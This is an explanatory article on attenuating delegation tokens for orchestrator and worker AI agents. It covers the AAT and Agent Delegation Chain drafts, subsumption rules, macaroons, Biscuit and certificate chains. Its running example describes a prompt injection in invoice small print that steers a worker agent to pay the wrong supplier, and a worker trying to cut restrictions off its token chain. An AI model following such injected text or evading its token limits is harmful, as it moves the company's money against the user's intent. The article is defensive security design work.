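# Cryptographic least privilege for orchestrator and worker agents

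## What goes wrong when a worker inherits all of its orchestrator's permissions?

Cryptographic least privilege is a way to limit what one AI agent can do with authority it receives from another. Here, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it read files, query databases, send messages or move money. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, the workers. Under cryptographic least privilege, each worker gets a digitally signed permission that covers only its own part, and a program in front of each tool checks this permission before the tool runs.

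Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (the AAT draft), proposes one format for such permissions. The AAT draft is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not itself a standard. When announcing the draft, Niyikiza wrote that an agent in current multi-agent systems receives authority for a whole session or workflow and carries it unchanged into every tool call and to every sub-agent, but gave no figures for how common this is. Consistent with this description, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 primary sources and found few documented deployments that reliably keep an agent's actions traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open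 to challenge afterwards.

### Three invoices and one payment

Suppose a company's accounts clerk, the user, asks an orchestrator to settle some invoices. A company server, the root issuer, signs the first permission, which limits all authority below it. From 12:00 to 13:00, the orchestrator may read invoices 101, 102 and 103, and may pay suppliers A, B or C up to 5,000 per call. The orchestrator then gives a worker one job, which is to pay supplier B the 240 owed on invoice 102.

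The worker pays by calling a payment tool. A verifier, which the AAT draft calls an "enforcement point", permits or denies each call before it reaches the tool. The company has configured the verifier with a trust anchor, the root issuer's public key, which the verifier uses to check the issuer's signature.

Suppose the orchestrator passes its own permission on to the worker. The worker needs to make only one payment of 240 to one supplier, but it can read all three invoices and pay any of the three suppliers. Each payment can be almost 21 times as large as the 240 it needs to pay.

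Giving a worker all of its orchestrator's permissions violates the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. If ten workers inherit the orchestrator's permission to make payments and a payment goes astray, any of the ten could have made it.

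### Why an instruction does not bind the worker

The orchestrator can tell the worker to pay only supplier B, but the worker receives both that instruction and the invoice as text. The orchestrator forwards the invoice so that the worker can check the amount. Suppose someone has added a line in small print to invoice 102 saying that supplier B's account has moved to supplier C and that the sum now due is 5,000. Text that plants instructions like this is called a prompt injection.

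A language model produces its next action from everything in its input, including both the orchestrator's sentence and the small print. Developers can mark the source of each piece of text and train the model to give the orchestrator's text priority, which makes the small print less likely to succeed. But the model still makes the decision, and no separate step checks the finished payment against the rule "only supplier B" and stops it if it breaks the rule.

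A worker can encounter malicious instructions while doing its assigned work. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool is both something an agent needs permission to use and a source of untrusted content. In their example, an agent may be authorized to read an email inbox whose messages contain an attacker's instructions. The researchers therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which text from a tool gains the user's authority, as well as a weakness of the model.

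A verifier receives the call itself, which specifies the payment tool, supplier C, and an amount of 5,000. It compares those values with the signed permission and does not use the invoice or the worker's reasons. If the permission covers only supplier B, the verifier denies the call, however persuasive the small print was. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying principle complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by checking each tool call as it is made, whereas many systems grant a broad credential once at the start.

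But in the example the worker holds the orchestrator's permission, which covers supplier C and allows 5,000, so the verifier correctly lets the payment through. An outside check is necessary, but it only helps if the permission it enforces fits the worker's task. The orchestrator has to derive a narrower permission for the worker that covers 240 to supplier B.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same failure in a compiler. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, gave its compiler a licence to write to files in the compiler's own directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler's licence covered that file, so the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output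 replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find the faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler gained its licence. He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to state which applied to which file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. By Hardy's last count, the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

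A worker with inherited permissions is a deputy of this kind. The invoice's author has no right to move the company's money, but can suggest where it should go to a worker that does have that right. The worker is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, because an attacker at Tymshare could choose only a file name, while the invoice's author can write paragraphs of argument.

Hardy favoured passing capabilities instead of bare names. The user would send the debugging request with a capability, which is a single object that both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

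The chapter *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who in 1966 set out a design for an operating system that runs many programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, each of which points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and states what the computation may do with it, such as read it or write to it. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that entitles whoever presents it to use the object it names. Ordinary systems instead use access lists, in which each file carries a list of who may use it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in a formal model of programs that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different.

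Niyikiza applies the idea to agents. The worker acts under a delegation token, a signed statement of what its holder may do, until when, and with which key, and has no standing authority of its own to misuse. But Niyikiza cautions that if a token covers more than one resource, injected text can still steer the agent among them. In the example, a token that covers suppliers A, B and C does not protect the company from a payment to the wrong one.

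### Signatures, hashes and keyed hashes

In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the operating system maintains the lists of capabilities, so a program cannot add an entry to its own. The worker and the payment tool may run on machines owned by different companies, with no shared operating system to maintain such lists. The ticket itself therefore has to be unforgeable, and cryptography provides this.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over some data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature but cannot make a new one. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the United States government standard for such algorithms, says that a signature exposes unauthorized changes to the data, authenticates the signer, and gives the recipient evidence to show to a third party. Signing leaves the data readable. A valid signature also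 doesn't mean that the content is sensible, because a permission that is far too broad can be signed and verified like any other data.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short digest, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same digest, so a digest identifies one exact text. The digest alone doesn't show who wrote the text, because computing it requires no key and an attacker who changes the text can compute a matching new digest.

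A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes a secret key into the computation. Two parties who share the key can tell that a message came from one of them and that nobody else has altered it. This is a problem for delegation because anyone who can check a token can also create one. Asor's Internet-Draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) makes this objection to macaroons, an older kind of token that relies on HMAC. In the example, a payment service able to check the orchestrator's permission could also write a new permission for itself. The AAT draft forbids signing its tokens with HMAC for a related reason, which is that shared keys cannot tie a token to one particular holder.

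### What the orchestrator's token contains

The AAT draft builds on a widely used format. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a token as a set of claims written in JSON, a text format for name-value pairs. A signed token has three parts separated by full stops: a header that names the algorithm, the claims, and a signature or HMAC over both. Anyone who obtains a signed token can read its claims. The parts look scrambled only because they are encoded to be safe to put in a web request.

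Some of the claim names come from the 2015 standard and others from later documents, including the AAT draft. This is the root token of the example, the one that the root issuer signs for the orchestrator:

| Claim | Meaning | Value in the root token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, which signed the token | The company's root issuer |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this token | A string that no other token has |
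| `iat` | Time of issue | 12:00 |
| `exp` | Time of expiry | 13:00 |
| `cnf` | The public key whose private half the holder must use | The orchestrator's public key |
| `del_depth` | Number of delegations between the root and this token | 0 |
| `del_max_depth` | Largest number of delegations in the chain | 2 |
| `authorization_details` | The tools, with a constraint on each argument | `read_invoice`: invoice is 101, 102 or 103. `pay_supplier`: supplier is A, B or C; amount is from 0 to 5,000 |

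A constraint is a condition that a tool call's argument must meet, such as the maximum amount in the last row. The lower bound of 0 rules out negative payments, which a maximum alone would allow.

Without the `cnf` claim this would be a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. In OAuth, the common framework for giving applications limited access to a user's accounts, the holder of a bearer token does not have to prove possession of any key, so a copy works as well as the original. Jones and Hardt warn that a token placed in a web address is very likely to end up in a log. Agents add a further risk, because injected instructions may get a worker to print any bearer token in the text its model can see.

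### Three ways to compromise a worker

What an attacker can do with a worker depends on what the attacker has obtained.

An attacker who copies a token, perhaps from a log or an intercepted message, has only its text. If it is a bearer token, the text is enough to make payments until 13:00. If the token names a key, the attacker can read which suppliers the company pays and up to what amount, but Niyikiza notes that nobody can use the token without the matching private key.

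An attacker who steals a worker's private key can sign requests as that worker from another machine, even when the real worker is switched off. Tokens are not secret in the way keys are, so it is safest to assume the attacker has the worker's token too. The attacker can then do everything the token permits until it expires.

Tying the token to a key does not protect against a steered worker. The attacker has neither the token nor the key, but the small print on invoice 102 changes what the worker requests, and the worker signs that request with its own key, so the signature is valid. Only the constraints in the token can stop the payment, and if the worker has the orchestrator's full permission, those constraints allow a payment of 5,000 to supplier C.

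## How does an orchestrator narrow a worker's permissions?

An orchestrator narrows a worker's permissions through attenuation, which means making a new token with authority equal to or narrower than its parent's. It can do this locally, without contacting the root issuer. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, describes the same pattern. An orchestrator passes part of its authority to another agent, which may pass on a smaller part, and each step should only narrow the authority. Existing bearer tokens typically carry a list of permissions fixed at issue, with no built-in way to check this narrowing over several steps.

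### Permissions as sets of tool calls

Niyikiza defines the authority of a token T as a set, C(T). The set contains every tool call that T permits, together with the call's arguments. The root token in the example permits a payment of 240 to supplier B, so this call is a member of its set:

`pay_supplier(supplier = B, amount = 240) ∈ C(root)`

A payment of 6,000 to supplier B is not a member, and neither is any payment to supplier D. Every child token must then satisfy one rule:

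`C(child) ⊆ C(parent)`

A child token can permit only calls that its parent token permits, though it may permit all of them. Because this rule applies to each delegation, no token in the chain can permit a call that the root token forbids.

A verifier checks the rule by comparing the constraints that describe the two sets, because it can't list everything in both. The root token permits only three `read_invoice` calls, but the number of different payments it permits has no limit, because an amount can be any number from 0 to 5,000. Restricting amounts to whole cents would still leave 1,500,003 different payments.

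An orchestrator can narrow a worker's permissions one argument at a time. The root token permits a payment if the supplier is on its list and the amount is in its range, and neither test depends on the other. If a child token's suppliers are all on the parent's list and its amounts are all in the parent's range, the parent permits every payment that the child permits. Niyikiza writes c_child ⊑ c_parent when every value that satisfies the child's constraint also satisfies the parent's. A child token is within its parent if it has no tools that the parent lacks and this relation holds for each argument that the parent constrains.

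Testing arguments separately limits what one token can express. Suppose a worker should be allowed to pay up to 240 to supplier B and up to 900 to supplier C. A token that lists both suppliers and allows amounts up to 900 would also let the worker pay 900 to supplier B. The AAT draft allows only one entry per tool in a token, so the orchestrator would have to derive a separate token for each supplier.

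### Building the worker's token

At 12:05 the orchestrator has its own token, the matching private key, and the worker's public key. The AAT draft's procedure then goes as follows.

1. **Choose the tools.** The worker has to read the invoice and pay it, so the orchestrator keeps both `read_invoice` and `pay_supplier`. It may leave out any tool but cannot add one. Tool names must match character for character, so `Pay_Supplier` would be a new tool.
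2. **Tighten the constraints.** The orchestrator changes the invoice from "101, 102 or 103" to exactly 102, the supplier from "A, B or C" to exactly B, and the largest amount from 5,000 to 240.
3. **Shorten the lifetime.** The time of issue is the current time, 12:05. The orchestrator may choose any later expiry up to its own token's, which is 13:00, and it chooses 12:10.
4. **Limit further delegation.** The worker's token is one delegation away from the root. By setting the maximum to one as well, the orchestrator prevents the worker from delegating any further.
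5. **Name the worker's public key.** It takes the place of the orchestrator's key in the `cnf` claim. The private key itself never appears in the token.
6. **Record the parent hash.** This digest of the orchestrator's token ties the new token to that one parent.
7. **Sign.** The orchestrator signs with the private key that matches its own token and gives a digest of its public key as the issuer.

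The new token also gets its own identifier. Next to its parent, it looks like this:

| Claim | Root token | Worker's token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's root issuer | Digest of the orchestrator's public key |
| `iat` | 12:00 | 12:05 |
| `exp` | 13:00 | 12:10 |
| `cnf` | The orchestrator's public key | The worker's public key |
| `del_depth` | 0 | 1 |
| `del_max_depth` | 2 | 1 |
| `par_hash` | None | Digest of the root token |
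| `read_invoice` | Invoice is 101, 102 or 103 | Invoice is 102 |
| `pay_supplier` | Supplier is A, B or C; amount is from 0 to 5,000 | Supplier is B; amount is from 0 to 240 |

In the token itself, the permissions in the last two rows are JSON:

```
"tools": {
  "read_invoice": {
    "invoice": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 102 }
  },
  "pay_supplier": {
    "supplier": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "B" },
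    "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 240 }
  }
}
```

With this token, the verifier denies the payment of 5,000 to supplier C requested in the small print. It would also deny a request to read invoice 101.

The orchestrator could have restricted the payment more tightly by setting the amount to exactly 240. The range lets the worker pay less, for example if supplier B gives a discount for prompt payment.

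The procedure doesn't require the orchestrator to narrow a worker's permissions. Niyikiza allows a child token to have the same tools, constraints and expiry as its parent. This can be useful for moving a permission from one key to another, though Niyikiza suggests that verifiers may log such tokens as unusual. The parent token stays valid after the orchestrator derives a child from it, so the orchestrator can derive more tokens for the workers that handle invoices 101 and 103.

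### Comparing one constraint with another

The verifier tests the call only against the leaf token, the last in the chain. The root token's limit of 5,000 therefore holds only if the verifier also runs a subsumption check, which compares each child token with its parent and rejects any child that grants broader permissions.

The June 2026 version of the AAT draft has nine constraint types. The table gives the rules for six of them, with one valid and one invalid child for each. An `all` constraint joins several constraints, called clauses, with "and", while an `any` constraint joins them with "or".

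| Type | Rule for the child | Parent | Valid child | Invalid child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exact` | Same value | B | B | C |
| `range` | Bounds equal or tighter | 0 to 5,000 | 0 to 240 | At most 240, with no minimum |
| `one_of` | Only values from the parent's list | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102 | 102, 104 |
| `not_one_of` | All the parent's exclusions, and perhaps more | Not C | Not C or D | Not D |
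| `all` | A separate, equal or tighter clause for each parent clause | 0 to 5,000, and not 0 | 0 to 240, and not 0 | 0 to 240 |
| `any` | Each child clause fits inside one parent clause | 0 to 100, or 200 to 5,000 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 240 |

The invalid `range` child drops the minimum, so it would permit negative payments. The invalid `not_one_of` child excludes as many suppliers as its parent but allows supplier C, which the parent excludes. The invalid `any` child permits 150, which is outside both of the parent's ranges.

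The other three types are `wildcard`, `subset` and `contains`. `wildcard` accepts any value. A child may replace it with any constraint, but may use `wildcard` only where its parent does. `subset` and `contains` apply to arguments that are lists. If a tool took a list of invoices, `subset` would specify which invoices may appear on it, and a child could only remove invoices from that set. `contains` would specify which invoices must appear, and a child could only add to them.

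The `all` rule takes the most work to check, because the verifier has to pair each parent clause with a different child clause that fits inside it. Suppose the parent's clauses are "at most 5,000" and "at most 300", and the child's are "at most 240" and "at most 1,000". If the verifier first pairs "at most 240" with "at most 5,000", the remaining child clause, "at most 1,000", does not fit inside "at most 300". The verifier then swaps the pairs, and the check passes. Niyikiza's algorithm tries pairings this way until one works or none remain.

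A child may also use a different type from its parent, but only in the combinations that the draft lists. An `exact` constraint can replace a `range` that includes its value or a `one_of` list that contains it, as happens in the worker's token. The verifier must reject any unlisted combination. For example, replacing `one_of` with `not_one_of` would turn "A, B or C" into "anyone except D", which permits suppliers that aren't on the parent's list.

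Some of the rejected children are narrower than their parents. If the root token had allowed "any supplier except C", the orchestrator could not narrow this to "exactly B", because the draft does not allow `exact` under `not_one_of`. It could only exclude more suppliers one by one. A range from 50 to 150 lies within "0 to 100, or 100 to 200", but it fails the `any` rule because it doesn't fit inside either clause alone. These refusals are safe, but they mean a root issuer should list what it permits if it wants orchestrators to be able to narrow the list.

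In most of the AAT draft's rules, a narrower child "subsumes" its parent, but in the rule for `any`, a parent clause subsumes the narrower child clause. The symbol ⊑ always has the narrower constraint on the left.

### Why parent and child must name the same arguments

The orchestrator might want to tie the payment to its invoice. If the payment tool accepts an `invoice` argument, the orchestrator could try to add "invoice is exactly 102" to the worker's `pay_supplier` permission. The verifier would reject the token, even though the addition looks like one more restriction.

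Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, the AAT draft requires each call to include every argument the token names and no others. Niyikiza calls this closed-world mode. The root token names `supplier` and `amount`, so it permits only payment calls with exactly these two arguments. A child token that also named `invoice` would permit only calls with all three. No call could satisfy both tokens, so C(child) would not be a subset of C(parent).

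Removing a name fails for the same reason. A child that named only `supplier` would permit calls without an amount, which the parent forbids. This could be serious if the payment tool filled in a missing amount with the supplier's whole outstanding balance.

Closed-world mode also protects against arguments that nobody anticipated. Suppose the payment tool has an optional `account` argument that overrides the bank account on file. The small print could contain an instruction to pay supplier B the correct amount into a different account. Neither token lists `account`, so the verifier denies any call that includes it.

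If a parent token names no arguments for a tool, it permits any arguments, and a child token may then name any of them. To constrain some arguments but leave another free, the root issuer has to name the free one with a `wildcard`. If the root token's `pay_supplier` entry had included a `wildcard` for `invoice`, the orchestrator could have limited the payment to invoice 102. But every payment call would then have to include an invoice, because the AAT draft has no optional arguments in this mode. The root issuer therefore has to anticipate which arguments an orchestrator may later need to limit.

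### Scopes and requests in the Agent Delegation Chain draft

The Agent Delegation Chain draft, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), has the same aim but represents permissions differently. A token contains a list of scopes, which name the permitted operations, and a separate list of constraints.

Scopes are lowercase names with dots between their parts, such as `payments.send`. A star may replace everything after a dot, so `payments.*` covers `payments.send`, `payments.refund.partial` and the narrower wildcard `payments.refund.*`. It doesn't cover `payments` alone or `paymentsarchive.read`. The star must be the whole last part. A verifier rejects any token that contains the scope `*`, `payments.re*` or `payments.*.read`.

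These restrictions keep the comparison simple, because for any two scopes, either one contains the other or they don't overlap. If the star could appear in the middle, `payments.*.read` and `payments.eu.*` would both cover `payments.eu.read`, though neither would contain the other.

The constraint types include `max`, `min`, `one_of`, `not_one_of` and `prefix`, which sets how a text must begin. Another type, `rank`, covers ordered levels, such as no outgoing network access, internal access only, or access to anywhere. A child token must repeat each of its parent's constraints in an equal or tighter form, because leaving one out would remove the limit. It may also add constraints, so the orchestrator could tie the payment to invoice 102 even if the root token did not mention invoices.

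One drawback of this flexibility is that Asor has no closed-world mode, so an argument that no constraint covers can take any value. If nobody had constrained `account`, the worker could send the 240 to any account. The constraints also apply to the token's whole list of scopes, whereas the AAT draft attaches each one to an argument of a particular tool. Asor also does not define how a verifier finds the argument that a constraint such as `max_rows` refers to, so a company would have to define this for its own tools.

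The two drafts also differ in how precisely they define the comparison. Asor requires the child's permitted values to be a subset of the parent's and gives examples for constraints of the same type, but does not say which types may replace which. One verifier might therefore let a child's "B" replace a parent's "anyone except C" while another refuses it. Niyikiza lists the permitted combinations so that any two verifiers reach the same answer.

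Asor's method of building the child is different too. The orchestrator starts from a request for permissions and computes the meet of the request and the parent. The meet is the widest permission that lies within both. Suppose a request asks for more than the orchestrator can give:

| | Parent | Request | Child (the meet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | `payments.*` | `payments.send` | `payments.send` |
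| Suppliers | A, B, C | B, D | B |
| Largest amount | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Expiry | 13:00 | 12:10 | 12:10 |

The child takes the narrower limit in each row, so its permissions never exceed the parent's, whatever was requested. Under the AAT draft's procedure, a token for 10,000 would be invalid, and the verifier would deny every call made with it.

The meet does not limit the token to what the task needs. In the table, the child token still allows a payment of 5,000, although the worker needs only 240. If the worker writes the request and injected text leads it to ask for everything, the meet gives it the orchestrator's full permission. The orchestrator therefore needs to base the request on the task it is delegating. A dishonest orchestrator could skip the meet and sign a broader token, so Asor's verifier still compares every child token with its parent.

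### Constraints that are too hard to compare

Both drafts allow only simple constraint types, which leaves out some useful ones. For example, a company might want to describe permitted file names or payment references with a regular expression, a compact pattern for text. Testing one value against a regular expression is usually easy, but the subsumption check is harder because it has to establish that every text matching the child's expression also matches the parent's.

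A program can always work this out for the basic regular expressions in computer science textbooks, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the expressions. Many programming languages also support backreferences, which require the same piece of text to appear again. For example, an expression with a backreference can match any word followed by a hyphen and the same word, such as "paid-paid".

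Backreferences make the subsumption check undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. *The Equivalence Problem of E-Pattern Languages with Regular Constraints is Undecidable* (2024) shows that no program can always decide whether two patterns of a certain kind match exactly the same texts. These patterns are made of fixed letters and variables. Each variable stands for the same text wherever it appears, and a basic regular expression limits what that text may be. Regular expressions with backreferences can express all such patterns, so a program that could always do the subsumption check could also decide whether two of them match the same texts, by running the check in both directions. The paper's result therefore rules out such a program.

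General policy languages have a similar problem because they can combine conditions in many ways. A verifier can avoid it by comparing the text of two policies without working out what they permit. *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (Niyikiza, 2026), the March version of the AAT draft, did this for four types that the June version removed from the core set. Two regular expressions had to be identical, as did two uses of `not`, which reverses another constraint. For conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), the child had to copy the parent's condition and join further ones to it with "and".

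Even this rule needed care over brackets. Take a parent that permits amounts below 10,000 and a child with this condition:

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

In CEL, `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". The child's condition starts with its parent's, but CEL groups the "and" first, so the final "or" permits any amount below 1,000,000, a hundred times the parent's limit. The March version required brackets around every added condition to keep an "or" inside them from loosening the parent's condition.

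The March rules contained a mistake in the fourth type, the file pattern. A star matched any characters except the folder separator, so `/data/*` covered `/data/q3.pdf` but not `/data/reports/q3.pdf`. The comparison rule nevertheless accepted `/data/reports/*` as a child of `/data/*`, because the child's text began with the parent's fixed part and was longer, so the child could open files that its parent could not. Niyikiza had described these text rules as sound, meaning that they never accept a child that allows more than its parent.

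Under the June version, anyone can still propose an extra type for a public registry, but the proposal must include a comparison procedure that always finishes, is sound, and gives the same answer in any two implementations. The procedure may refuse some children even if they are narrower. Niyikiza's sample proposal limits file access to a folder, and both the call and the comparison use the path after resolving any `..` ("go up one folder"). Without this step, `/data/reports/../payroll.pdf` would seem to be in the reports folder, though it is actually in `/data/`. Asor's `prefix` type compares only the text, so it would accept this path for a worker limited to `/data/reports/`.

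Evidence that the remaining rules are sound is still limited. Niyikiza describes the subsumption rules as the new part of the design and says that formal verification is in progress. A program that searched for counterexamples with up to eight constraints and eight values found none, but such a search can't rule out larger ones. Tenuo, Niyikiza's company, publishes a software library with tests that compare the code against the formal models. One test confirms that an `any` child may drop a clause. All these checks come from Niyikiza, the draft's author, who has invited others to publish independent analyses.

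### Why a verifier must refuse unknown constraints

Some companies may run older verifiers than others, so a verifier can receive a token with a constraint type it doesn't support. For example, if the orchestrator uses a newly registered type that limits payments to weekdays, an older verifier can't check the call against that constraint or compare the constraint with the parent token's.

If the verifier skipped the constraint, the worker could pay on a Sunday, which the token's issuer didn't intend to allow. Both drafts therefore require the verifier to deny the call. This can block legitimate work until someone updates the verifier, so an orchestrator should use a new constraint type only where it knows the verifier supports it.

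The AAT draft does, however, require a verifier to ignore unknown claims outside the permissions. Companies can use such claims for harmless extra information, such as a tracking number. But if an orchestrator invented a `max_payments` claim and placed it beside the expiry time with a value of 1, the verifier would not enforce the limit, even though the token would look stricter.

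## What stops a worker from removing the restrictions?

The worker's token permits payments of up to 240 to supplier B, while the root token permits up to 5,000 to any of three suppliers. A worker that follows the small print on invoice 102 may try to get around its own token. It can't change 240 to 5,000 in the text, because the orchestrator's signature would no longer match. But it could cut its token off the end of the chain and present the rest, because the root token is valid on its own and has a genuine signature from the root issuer.

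A worker may be able to remove restrictions even when every token is signed. In *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, López-Alt (2013) points out that in a simple chain where each new restriction comes with a new signature, an attacker can remove restrictions by removing their signatures. A secure design has to make the shorter chain useless to anyone who received only the longer one. Macaroons, Biscuit and certificate chains each do this by withholding a different secret from the worker.

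### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduced a bearer token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a single tag computed with a keyed hash (HMAC).

Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to the orchestrator. It starts from a secret root key, k, and uses each tag as the key for the next:

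```
t0 = HMAC(k,  identifier)
t1 = HMAC(t0, "supplier is A, B or C")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "amount is from 0 to 5,000")
```

In general, if mᵢ is the i-th caveat, then tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, mᵢ). The orchestrator receives the identifier, the two caveats and t2. It never sees k, t0 or t1. To narrow the permission for the worker, it continues the same calculation:

```
t3 = HMAC(t2, "supplier is B")
t4 = HMAC(t3, "amount is from 0 to 240")
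```

The worker receives the identifier, all four caveats and t4.

To remove the last caveat, the worker would have to present t3, the correct tag for the first three caveats. It knows t4 and the text of the last caveat, but t4 was calculated from that text with t3 as the key, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an HMAC key from its output. The worker could calculate t3 from the beginning only if it had k. Replacing 240 with 5,000 also fails, because calculating the new tag would require t3 as the key.

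The worker can still add caveats, since it has t4. Added caveats can't loosen the restrictions, because the payment service permits a request only if every caveat holds. If the worker adds "amount is from 0 to 10,000", the limit of 240 still applies.

Macaroon caveats are free-form conditions that the target service evaluates when a request arrives, so macaroons need no subsumption check. A verifier with a whole AAT chain could also do without one by testing the call against every token in the chain. But the subsumption check in Niyikiza's design lets anyone who has the chain confirm that each step narrowed the authority, without waiting for a request.

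The orchestrator must not reveal its own macaroon to the worker. A macaroon's tag is also the key for extending it, so a worker that learned the orchestrator's tag, t2, could use the orchestrator's full permission or derive a macaroon with fewer restrictions than the one it was given.

López-Alt proves the security of this construction using a game. An attacker may collect macaroons, and wins by producing a valid one that it neither received nor could have made by adding caveats to one it received. Removing a caveat therefore counts as a forgery. The proof requires the keyed hash's output to look random to anyone without the key. It also assumes that an attacker who obtains both a macaroon and a narrower one derived from it gets the broader one first, which excludes an attacker who compromises the worker and later the orchestrator. This limits the proof but does not point to a known attack,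 and such an attacker would have the orchestrator's broader permission anyway.

### Tying a macaroon to one worker

Anyone who copies a plain macaroon can use it. Niyikiza contrasts macaroons with the AAT draft on this point, writing that HMAC chaining provides attenuation but not proof of possession. Proof of possession is a fresh signature showing that the presenter controls a particular private key. The chain itself doesn't provide this proof, but Birgisson and colleagues describe caveats that require it.

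The simplest protection against a copied macaroon is a caveat requiring each request to include a message signed with a certain private key. The orchestrator could add this caveat, specifying the worker's key, before handing over the macaroon. Someone who copied the macaroon could not remove the caveat or produce the signature. Madden's slides *Macaroons* (2024) list `cnf`, the claim that names a holder's key, among the standard OAuth fields that can serve as caveats.

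A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. Suppose the orchestrator wants a login service to confirm the worker's identity before each payment:

1. The orchestrator picks a fresh key, r, and encrypts it twice. One copy, together with the condition to check, is for the login service. The other is for the payment service, and the orchestrator encrypts it with t4.
2. It puts both copies into a new caveat, calculates t5, and gives the worker the resulting macaroon.
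3. The worker sends the first copy to the login service, which decrypts it, checks who the worker is, and uses r as the root key for a second macaroon, called a discharge.
4. The worker sends both macaroons to the payment service. Starting from k, the payment service recalculates t4, decrypts r, and checks the discharge.

The discharge can expire within seconds or minutes, so a stolen copy soon stops working. The payment service doesn't need a direct relationship with the login service.

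These signature caveats accumulate. If the payment service requires the orchestrator's signature on every request, each macaroon derived from the orchestrator's inherits that caveat. Both the orchestrator and the worker would then have to sign each of the worker's payments. A signature caveat is therefore easiest to use for the last worker in a chain, and it only works if the target service can check it. An AAT child token instead names a new key in place of its parent's, so only the last holder signs the request.

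### Biscuit

Any service that can check a macaroon can also create one, which was one reason for developing Biscuit. *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that Clever Cloud, a hosting company, wanted a token that holders could narrow like a macaroon but that services could check with a public key.

The first version of Biscuit merged the signatures on all parts of a token into one. This worked but was complex to implement, so version 2 replaced it with a chain of ordinary signatures.

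A Biscuit token consists of blocks. The first grants rights, and each later block adds checks that a request must pass. Each block also contains the public key that must verify the next block. The following calculation leaves out version numbers and some optional fields, and writes `sk` for a private key and `pk` for its public key:

```
s0 = Sign(sk0, block 0 and pk1)
s1 = Sign(sk1, block 1 and pk2)
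```

The root issuer owns `sk0`. When it creates block 0, which permits payments up to 5,000 to the three suppliers, it also generates a new key pair, `sk1` and `pk1`. It puts `pk1` in the part it signs and sends `sk1` with the token. The orchestrator needs `sk1` to add a block.

To narrow the token, the orchestrator generates another key pair, `sk2` and `pk2`. It writes block 1, which limits payments to 240 for supplier B, and signs both the block and `pk2`. It then sends the worker both blocks and `sk2`, but not `sk1`.

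| Token | Blocks | Private key that travels with it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's | 0 | `sk1` |
| Worker's | 0 and 1 | `sk2` |

If the worker removes block 1, the token ends with block 0, which contains `pk1`. The verifier then requires the token to come with `sk1`. The worker can read `pk1` and the signature made with `sk1`, but can't calculate `sk1` from them. It can't calculate `sk1` from `sk2` either, because the orchestrator generated `sk2` separately.

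A holder can also seal a token by replacing the last private key with a signature made with that key. The signature shows that whoever sealed the token knew the key, but the next holder can't add blocks. The Rust library *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* stores the data, next key and signature of each block. After the blocks, it stores a final proof, which is either the private key or the closing signature.

López-Alt uses a similar defence in a public-key version of macaroons. The last holder finishes the macaroon by signing its identifier with the last private key in the chain. Without this step, a worker could cut off the end of the chain. López-Alt proves that nobody can remove restrictions from the finished macaroon if the signature scheme is secure.

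Biscuit's keys protect the blocks but do not identify the holder. Anyone who copies the worker's token also gets `sk2`, which is part of it. Sealing the token doesn't stop a thief from using it, because the closing signature is the same for every request and the thief can send it again.

### Certificate chains

In a certificate chain, the holder keeps its private key, and each certificate, signed with one key, gives authority to another key. SPKI/SDSI, a system from the 1990s, works this way, and Asor calls it the ancestor of the current proposals. UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network) is a more recent token format with the same basic pattern, and the AAT draft applies that pattern to agents' tool calls.

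In the example, the worker can read the root token, and it needs a copy if it has to present the whole chain. This is safe because the root token names the orchestrator's public key, so the verifier accepts a request made with the root token alone only if the orchestrator's private key signed that request.

| What the worker tries | Why the verifier denies it |
|---|---|
| Change 240 to 5,000 in its own token | The orchestrator's signature no longer matches |
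| Present the root token alone | The worker can't sign the request with the orchestrator's key |
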